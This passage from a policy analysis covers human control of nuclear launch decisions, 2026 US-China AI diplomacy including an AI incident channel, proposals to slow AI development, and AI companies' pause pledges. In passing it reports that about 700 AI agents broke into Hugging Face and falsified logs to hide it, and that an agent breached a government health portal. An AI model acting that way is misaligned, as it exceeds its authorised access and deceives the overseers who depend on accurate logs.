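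The timing also made the agreement convenient for both leaders. Biden had two months left in office and wanted to secure what he had gained. At the same meeting, Xi criticized American export controls and said he was ready to work with Trump. Because the agreement required neither side to give anything up, it was an easy way to show that the two countries could still reach one.

Most likely, the 2022 declarations supplied the principle and a year of direct diplomacy after Woodside produced China's agreement. This is weak evidence that one country's restraint leads another to restrain itself, because the United States had not restrained itself in any new way and China agreed to what was probably already its practice. The three proposals of November 2023 would have been a better test, since they would have required China to share information or change how its forces operated.

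### From a sensor to a launch

Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a human is "in the loop" when a weapon system needs a person to select and authorise specific targets. A human is "on the loop" when the system can act without approval but a person can step in to stop it. The Lima sentence refers only to "human control", which could mean either. Also, most of the ways AI could affect a nuclear war arise before or after the decision to launch.

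A launch would begin with a warning. Satellites and radars detect a possible missile, and software helps identify it. Suppose that a program screens 10,000 suspicious events a year and wrongly classifies one as an attack. If the officers who check its alarms catch 999 of every 1,000 false ones, a false warning will reach the president about once in a thousand years. If they have learned to trust the program and catch only half, one will reach the president about every two years, even though there is still a human in the loop. These numbers are invented, and real warning systems have more checks.

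Steene and Jenks call this excessive trust automation bias, in which people reflexively agree with a machine instead of using their own judgment. The Political Declaration's ten measures include training people against it. Unlike the Lima sentence, the American promise covers warning systems, because it includes actions that inform a decision. But it includes only "critical" actions, and Washington has not defined that word.

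Software might also advise a president by estimating how many missiles are coming, assessing the enemy's aims and ranking the possible responses. A president who has a few minutes and sees one option marked as best still makes the decision, and so keeps the Lima promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make.

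The decision itself is the only step that nearly everyone has covered, but the Lima sentence doesn't specify which human must control it. A government could let a regional commander launch on his own authority and still have a human in control. By contrast, the American promise refers to the President, and Britain's to "human political control".

After the decision to launch, someone has to encode the order, send it and act on it. AI could help choose routes or reassign targets if some missiles had already been destroyed. The Lima sentence does not cover these steps, but the American promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review does. Congress put a similar commitment into law in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which states that it is American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the President's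 nuclear decisions. A law is harder to drop than a summary of a meeting, but this one is a statement of policy, and its "should not" is weaker than the "will" of the 2022 review.

The wording is hardest to apply to automatic retaliation. A system might launch by itself if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the capital. A government could claim that a human controlled this decision because a leader had switched the system on in advance. That claim is much harder to defend under the American formula, because no human would check the information that triggered the launch.

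Finally, AI could plan and guide non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces, using conventional missiles or cyberattacks to destroy an enemy's radars, command posts or missile launchers. Such an attack would break no promise about nuclear launches, yet the victim might take it for the start of a larger strike and use its own nuclear weapons before it lost them. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review recognized the general danger and sought to avoid "unknowingly" crossing an "ambiguous threshold for adversary nuclear use". But no state has extended its promise of human control to cover such attacks.

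The pressure to automate comes mostly from lack of time. The United States claims in the 2022 review that it doesn't depend on launching while an attack is under way, because its forces could survive a first strike and retaliate afterwards. The three Western powers also promised in their joint paper to have procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider what to do. That may matter more than the promise of human control, because a government that expects to lose its weapons in the first half hour has a strong reason to let software speed up its response, whatever it has affirmed. Measures that gave the other side more time would also require the country taking them to give something up, so they might persuade a rival that couldn't inspect launch software.

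### A symbol or a shared floor?

Critics say the principle is empty until governments agree on how to apply it. The Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* warns that unconstrained use of AI in nuclear operations could increase the risk of war, and that the nuclear powers have not agreed how to put "a human in the loop" into practice or enforce it. When the group reviewed the factsheet in July 2026, the nuclear powers were not discussing how to do either. That month an assembly of Nobel laureates in Rome declared that the world was "embarking on an equally dangerous AI race" in the middle of a nuclear one. Doubts about the Lima statement began the day it was made, when Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* noted that it was unclear what the statement would lead to.

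The Lima sentence can be defended as having a modest purpose. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them, from nuclear risk reduction, which is about avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* describes risk reduction as less formal than arms control and includes unilateral measures in it. On this view, Lima set a minimum commitment. A future leader who wanted to automate launches would have to break a public promise, and officials who opposed the idea could cite that promise. The Arms Control Association itself grants that the various commitments are "meaningful first steps".

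The two governments had good reason to make the statement in 2024, because such a commitment is most useful before anyone wants to break it. If AI ever made a first strike look more achievable, frightened governments might find automatic retaliation tempting, and it would then be much harder to get them to rule it out. But Sullivan defended the statement as a foundation for further steps, and by July 2026 the two governments had taken none that would show either what the other's promise means in practice.

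### What governments have said since

The Trump administration did not at first make clear whether it would keep the American promise. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that in March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no new nuclear posture review and thought well of the one from 2018. His department no longer seemed to be using the 2022 document that contained the promise. But in May the administration restated the promise in its national report to the NPT review conference. The United States told the conference that it had also held a voluntary side event to discuss the report.

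These are the most recent statements on nuclear weapons that the Arms Control Association lists for each of the seven states:

| State | Occasion | What it promised or endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NPT report, May 2026 | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for informing and executing the President's decisions |
| Russia | NPT report, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgment, with strict oversight by the top leadership |
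| France | NPT report, 2026 | Refers back to the joint promise of 2022 |
| United Kingdom | Seoul summit, 2024 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | People take "ultimate responsibility", and "all relevant weapons systems" stay under human control |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" |
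| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Supports human control and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

In 2022 the American promise applied to "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The 2026 version leaves those words out, so one person somewhere in each process might be enough to satisfy it. The omission may only be tidier drafting, but without agreed definitions a rival has little besides the wording to judge the promise by.

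Russia answered Dean's request two years later, in December 2024, when it told the UN that it considers human control an important limit on weapons that use AI, and that the human who decides to use force bears the responsibility. It also opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. The objection has some merit, but it leaves each government free to decide what counts as control.

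The NPT conference could have turned the national reports into a common text, but it ended in May without consensus (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*).

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for a 2025 UN resolution on human control of nuclear weapons, although seven of them claim to follow that principle. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons for as long as such weapons exist. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

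The resolution's wording probably explains some of this opposition. Its demand applied to whole systems, not just launch decisions, so accepting it could have restricted how these states use AI in warning and communications. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) also opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is awkward for governments that rely on them for deterrence. But the United States and Russia also opposed a second, more general resolution on military AI, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). They seem to prefer commitments they write themselves. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the nuclear resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry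 and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Old divisions persisted that October, when China and Russia voted against a Japanese-led resolution in a UN committee for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). At a meeting in December, 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their arsenals under full human control. None of the nine attended, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

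The United States has also become less willing to sign general statements on military AI. It had endorsed the Seoul text, but both it and China declined to sign the declaration at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026. Britain and France were among the 35 countries that signed, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

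The United States and China came closest to renewing the Lima statement on 19 November 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent added that SI should not "be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This would cover far more than nuclear launches, perhaps including the conventional strikes that the earlier promises left out.

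It is also much vaguer. If AI makes the decision and a human only has to be "involved", a person who could have stopped an attack but didn't might count as involvement. The two governments have not explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it, and they would still have to settle which actions count as major, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

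It is also unclear whether both sides describe the same agreement. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. In Lima, by contrast, both governments had published the promise. China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He had said much the same at the White House in September, when he spoke of AI development in general (DNA's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*). CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the September summit also produced plans for a channel to deal with AI incidents.

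Bessent distinguished the understanding from the wider competition, in which he said the United States "must stay ahead". Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI, but neither has passed.

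Bessent also said that the leaders had discussed nuclear weapons, but Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026) describes that discussion as about preventing their spread. Ordering a nuclear launch would plainly be a major military action, so anyone who takes the Shenzhen understanding at face value can infer that it includes the human control of launch decisions that Biden and Xi affirmed. A Chinese planner who wanted a written American commitment would still have to rely on the NPT report that the United States issued on its own in May 2026.

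## What Washington and Beijing have offered each other on AI

Besides their statements on nuclear and military decisions, the American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has offered to slow AI development. The proposals to slow down have come from Amodei, whose call President Trump rejected, and from analysts outside government.

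### The September agreement

The White House published its account of the Trump–Xi summit late on Friday, 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. They would also set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", which some compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Treasury Secretary Bessent had focused on the channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before.

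The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two names probably cover the same subject, but the governments will have to agree on much harder wording when they define an incident.

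### What would trigger a warning

Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. Analysts suggested different thresholds to VOA. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

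Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. She said a message about any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

Triolo's trigger would cover a break-in like the one in July if the target were Chinese. Chan's might not, because by Amodei's account the July incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. A high threshold would leave out near misses, which may be the best warnings of worse incidents. A low one would require each government to tell its rival about many more failures, and every notice could reveal something about the model that failed.

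The channel would be most useful when nobody knows whether an attack was intended. Xiao warns that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a coordinated attack, and that AI leaves less time to check. A prompt message explaining that the incident was an accident could help, provided that the sender discovered the accident in time and the other side believed the message. Triolo points out that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. They would also need technical staff to run the channel and ways to protect sensitive information.

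### From September to November

The analysts VOA cited did not expect much from the next round, planned for around the time of the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country saw the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspected that the September results were already close to the most the relationship would allow. He said the United States was ahead in AI, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. He still thought dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure.

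Bessent described the plans in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (11 November 2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said they were setting up a direct channel for warnings. More than six weeks after the summit, then, the channel was apparently unfinished and the exchange of testing methods had not begun.

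It is unclear whether officials held a round of the dialogue around the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, or whether they agreed on what would count as an incident.

### Was there any restraint beforehand?

The two governments agreed to the dialogue and the channel. Neither government has to give up a capability or delay a model under them, and neither appears to have made a concession on AI to secure them.

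The American government's most recent steps went in the opposite direction. It ordered Anthropic in June to restrict foreign access to its new model, and Trump rejected a slowdown in September, less than two weeks before the summit. Some American companies had held back models or paused work by then, but not at their government's request or as an offer to China.

The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), published two days before the summit outcome, says that talks between the Treasury and Chinese economic planners had focused on financial stability and misuse of AI by malign actors. Governments can discuss a danger from criminals without admitting that their own companies are dangerous. The article urged the two sides to add loss of control, recursive self-improvement and crisis escalation to the agenda. An incident channel partly does this, since the governments could use it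 to report an American or Chinese model that had escaped its developer's control. The summer's accidents probably did more than goodwill to make the channel acceptable, because both governments could now imagine needing it.

### A promise not to attack

Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, has proposed one of the less demanding first moves for Washington. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had suggested that the great powers deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction". The sabotage could range from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres.

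Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that this threat is neither credible nor safe. He says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, particularly since there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. And a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike.

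Mazarr proposes that both countries formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States could make this its official doctrine, explain it publicly and show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that others did not think it meant to subjugate them. He would keep American development at full speed so that the country did not fall decisively behind. He would also have it collect as much intelligence as possible on Chinese AI and protect its data centres by hardening, hiding and dispersing them. Attackers would have less reason to try if they expected to fail or suffer retaliation.

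If Mazarr is right that such attacks are impractical, the United States would give up very little by promising not to carry them out, so Beijing would not learn much about American intentions from the promise. He acknowledges that promises alone would not remove the distrust and sees them as a basis for further measures. But hidden and dispersed data centres would also make it harder for China to see what the United States was building.

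Mazarr's plan relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that neither country ever gains an overwhelming advantage all at once. If recursive self-improvement produced a sudden jump, the country left behind would have a strong reason to break its promise. He grants that mere belief in such a jump could have the same effect.

### A pause after pulling ahead

China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written in the month before the leaders' May 2026 summit and after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, proposes restraint by whichever country has just pulled ahead. Whenever a new model crossed a defined threshold above the state of the art, a "defensive catch-up period" would follow, presumably to give others time to repair the weaknesses that the model could exploit. Washington would ask Beijing to promise the same restraint in case a Chinese model ever surpassed the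 American ones.

As the current leader, the United States would bear the burden first. China's promise would require nothing of China until it took the lead, so Washington could learn little from it before then. But the essay assumes that China will eventually catch up, and a country that expects to lose its lead has a selfish reason to establish such a rule while it is ahead. The two governments would still have to agree on the threshold, who would judge it and how long the period would last.

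The same essay proposes a more tangible exchange, in which Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos a capped amount to look for weaknesses in selected Chinese companies' software in return for Chinese restraint. This would give China part of the defensive benefit it missed when Anthropic excluded it from its own programme. Closer cooperation would depend on measurable changes in China's behaviour in cyberspace, and the United States would reaffirm that it would not target civilian infrastructure. Most of the plan is a bargain, but Washington could adopt the catch-up period or the infrastructure promise on its own.

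### Amodei's four levels

The third step of Amodei's September essay is coordination with authoritarian governments. He proposes four levels of agreement with China, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*:

1. a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons
2. testing of powerful models before release, covering cybersecurity, biological and alignment risks
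3. a mutually agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement
4. a full global pause, which he considers unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to verify

The first level would mostly extend to AI a promise that both countries have already made as members of the Biological Weapons Convention. The second would require companies to spend some time testing their models, which they have their own reasons to do. Only the third and fourth would clearly limit how fast anyone could develop AI. Amodei compares the third to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. Aditya Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that countries can count missiles by satellite, but nobody outside a data centre can see how quickly an AI model is improving its successor.

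None of the four levels is unilateral restraint. The Indian Express reports that Amodei does not want American companies to slow down alone if Chinese ones are free to keep advancing. He would start with narrow agreements and negotiate broader ones as the American lead grew.

### Stopping first

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a much more demanding first move. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, it would proceed as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

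Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years, far more time than the American lead could provide, and that the United States therefore probably needs China's agreement anyway. Amodei also rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

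A government that only wanted to win would be very unlikely to stop all its AI development, so a pause would be a far stronger signal than anything in Mazarr's plan. But the United States would have to decide how long to wait for China to respond. Gorbachev's first moratorium on nuclear tests lasted 19 months without an American answer. An American president who set a short deadline might end the pause before Beijing had decided how to interpret it, but a longer wait could lose the United States its lead.

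*the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests making a rough interim deal first and using the time gained to develop better ways to check compliance. This could shorten the time one country holds back alone, but both sides would have to accept weak safeguards at the start.

### How the governments read the call to slow down

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within two days. By the third day, Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that he also feared losing ground to China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried another approach, suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

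Beijing also hears Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins everything, and Bessent's that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. A Chinese official who takes them literally should expect the United States to race ahead if China slows down. Politicians exaggerate for voters, and both men later supported the incident channel, but neither has given China a reason to think that Washington would slow down if China did.

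The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from the global governance of AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes this commentary and also says that Xi himself called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The attribution to Xi is doubtful, because the phrase sounds more like the newspaper than like a leader about to visit Washington. Xi's government agreed to the dialogue later that month, so it was willing to discuss the risks, whatever it thought of Amodei's terms.

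The commentary reflects the distrust that Xiao describes. The idea of a race also makes it hard for either government to cooperate without seeming to give up an advantage. Xiao therefore prefers small practical steps, such as technical exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises that simulate AI failures, and talks about terminology. Xiao also suggests a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is uncertain, much like the channel agreed in September. None of these steps would slow AI development.

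Beijing may also be less worried about the frontier than Washington is. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If they are right, China could match a slowdown at the frontier without giving up much, while continuing to spread existing models through its economy. But a government that expects no decisive moment has less reason to want a slowdown.

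No Chinese company appears to have answered Amodei's call with a promise to slow down. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode recorded in the week after the essay, discussed whether China would slow too and described Zhipu and Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers, as "turning the crank".

### Slowing down while tightening chip controls

Amodei wants American companies to develop AI more slowly and the United States to make it harder for China to catch up. He supports restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival's outputs.

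If the United States asks China to slow down AI development while also trying to stop it from buying more computing capacity, Beijing can easily see this as containment. The United States already has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to The Korea Times. China Books Review expected Beijing to see stricter chip controls as a breach of the understanding that Trump and Xi reached at Busan, South Korea, in October 2025.

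Amodei's language about China does not help. A letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being labelled "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". Falcucci, the freelance policy adviser who wrote it, accepts that the case for controls may be sound, but would emphasise what both countries stand to lose. He cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats. He notes that it studied the public, not the leaders who would make the decision.

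Amodei replies that the controls make it possible to slow down. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that democracies need the largest possible lead over autocracies to have "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". Anthropic makes a similar case in its scenarios for 2028, where it attributes the democracies' lead in computing power partly to export controls. An Anthropic official told the US Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this policy, because it competes with Chinese developers.

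A hypothetical example shows why the reply is strong. Suppose an American company is nine months ahead and slows to half speed while its Chinese rivals continue at full speed. The rivals will catch up after 18 months. The American company will have made nine months' worth of progress in that time, so slowing down will have given it nine extra months for safety work. A sharper or milder slowdown would give it the same extra time, which always equals the lead if rivals continue at full speed.

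Suppose a shortage of chips holds the Chinese companies to 70% of full speed. They will need 45 months to catch up, and the American company will gain 22.5 extra months. This is close to the upper end of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The benefit depends on the controls slowing China down that much and on Chinese companies not finding ways around them.

But if both sides slow to half speed, the Americans will stay nine months' worth of progress ahead for as long as the deal lasts. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Keeping China behind lowers its payoff from joint restraint. The controls can therefore make it easier for the United States to slow down alone while giving China less reason to follow.

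They could also make the rivalry more dangerous. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming lead. According to China Books Review, the further behind Beijing thinks it is, the more it will be tempted by sabotage. Mazarr wants both governments to renounce this kind of attack.

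Goldstein and Salib would threaten to throttle China's AI development to obtain a mutual deal. This could make restrictions easier for China to accept if Washington said clearly what would end them and kept its word. Lifland would instead stop American development first and try to slow China only if negotiations failed, so that Beijing saw American restraint before it faced new pressure. Sheehan would keep chips out of the exchange.

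CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* recommends almost the opposite of Amodei's policy. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen would loosen domestic regulation so that American AI companies could keep growing, and would rely less on punitive trade measures. They do not regard China's pursuit of AI as an existential threat, and they warn that trade restrictions invite retaliation from China, which processes 90% of the world's rare earth minerals. Beijing might find looser trade controls more reassuring than a slowdown at Anthropic. But safety researchers would have no extra time, and the competition could continue as fast as before. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers expect the first country to reach AGI to win that competition.

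Washington has not offered Beijing Amodei's combination of chip controls and restraint. Trump has refused to slow American development, so any new controls would come without the restraint that Amodei says they are meant to make possible.

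## Company pledges to pause, 2018 to June 2026, and the arguments over slowing alone

AI companies made promises about slowing down years before Amodei took the idea to Washington. The oldest is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI wrote that it feared a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

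This pledge is odd because it applies only if OpenAI is behind. The rival doesn't have to hold back, but OpenAI has to decide that the rival is both ahead and careful enough to deserve help, and few companies think that well of a competitor. OpenAI has never announced that anyone had met the condition, and no other frontier developer appears to have adopted a similar clause. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, lists the promise as surviving along with the rest of the charter, which was still on the company's website in June 2026. But Altman (2026) left the promise out of *Our principles*, his April 2026 statement of the ideas that guide the company's work.

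### GPT-2 and its imitators

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a finished model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only a small version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company feared that people would use the model to fake news articles, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in November. The company asked nothing of its rivals. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model, and hoped to keep their number small at first while the field discussed what to do.

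Several groups copied OpenAI's caution. The developers of a model called GROVER also released it in steps, and Hugging Face withheld some of its models, according to OpenAI's own report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to prove that it was possible. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model while the company was still withholding it, and some of them also chose a staged release.

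One company's caution can therefore spread without any agreement, though this list is OpenAI's own and many of the imitators were academics with little money at stake. A single holdout can also make it fail. Once the Brown students had published their model, anyone could have one. Larger models from other developers were already available by November, when OpenAI said it was finishing its release schedule to give the field a "test case". It had found no strong evidence of misuse. Altman now calls the worry misplaced, but says OpenAI learned from it to release models gradually so that society can adapt.

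A developer can also lose control of its release schedule. In 2022, Stability AI offered access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### An early Claude

Amodei helped write the GPT-2 announcement before he left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 people and had just finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* dates the training to that spring and says the company chose to use the model, Claude, for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

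Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes Amodei's later account of the decision to hold Claude back. He had worried that releasing it would "kick off an arms race", and he thinks that "probably the world gained a few months". The gain could not have been much longer, because ChatGPT arrived within a few months. His estimate also assumes that a chatbot from a little-known start-up would have set off the same race.

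Anthropic withheld Claude without promising anyone that it would wait and without attaching conditions. It didn't announce the decision at the time, so rivals had no public example to follow. Withholding Claude may have gained a little time, but the decision became public too late to work as a signal. *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024) reports that Amodei compared the episode to the prisoner's dilemma because the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that don't.

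Some people believed that Anthropic had a policy of staying just behind the leading AI company, though by 2026 it was in the lead. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. The remark is second-hand, and none of the written pledges discussed here includes such a limit.

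### The promise to stop training

In September 2023 Anthropic went further with its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, says the commitment also covered deployment. The commitment depended on what Anthropic's own models could do, regardless of what other companies did.

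OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to the policy within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026), and California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks by law or in official codes. GovAI also sees the company frameworks as a foundation for these rules. But as Anthropic describes them, the rules require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which is much less demanding than requiring them to stop training when their safeguards fall behind.

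Anthropic is not known to have paused any training under the policy, but a pledge to pause can be useful as a deadline even if the company never pauses. Anthropic built safeguards that it might otherwise have postponed. To meet the third safety level, it developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the level into effect in May 2025 and judged the cost to the company reasonable.

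The company could easily change its promises. In 2023 it said that it would define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with third-level safeguards, without doing so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated, and the company's changelog shows that it had dropped the commitment in March, two months before the release. The company later added that it had defined the capabilities that would call for the fourth level, though it had not published the detailed warning tests it had originally promised.

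Anthropic objected to the suggestion that it could rewrite the policy whenever it liked. Its board must approve any change, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This slows changes, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance. Obsolete points out that the company risks only its reputation if it breaks a promise.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member describes the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". However, the old promise had value as a signal only because it bound the company.

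Anthropic also said that it had expected clear thresholds but had not found them. Its models now passed quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and stronger models appeared before longer studies could be finished. Some safeguards it had envisaged for later levels might be beyond any single company. RAND, for example, considered protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Governments had also been slower to act than Anthropic had hoped.

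Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix then lists three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is about to have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
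| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
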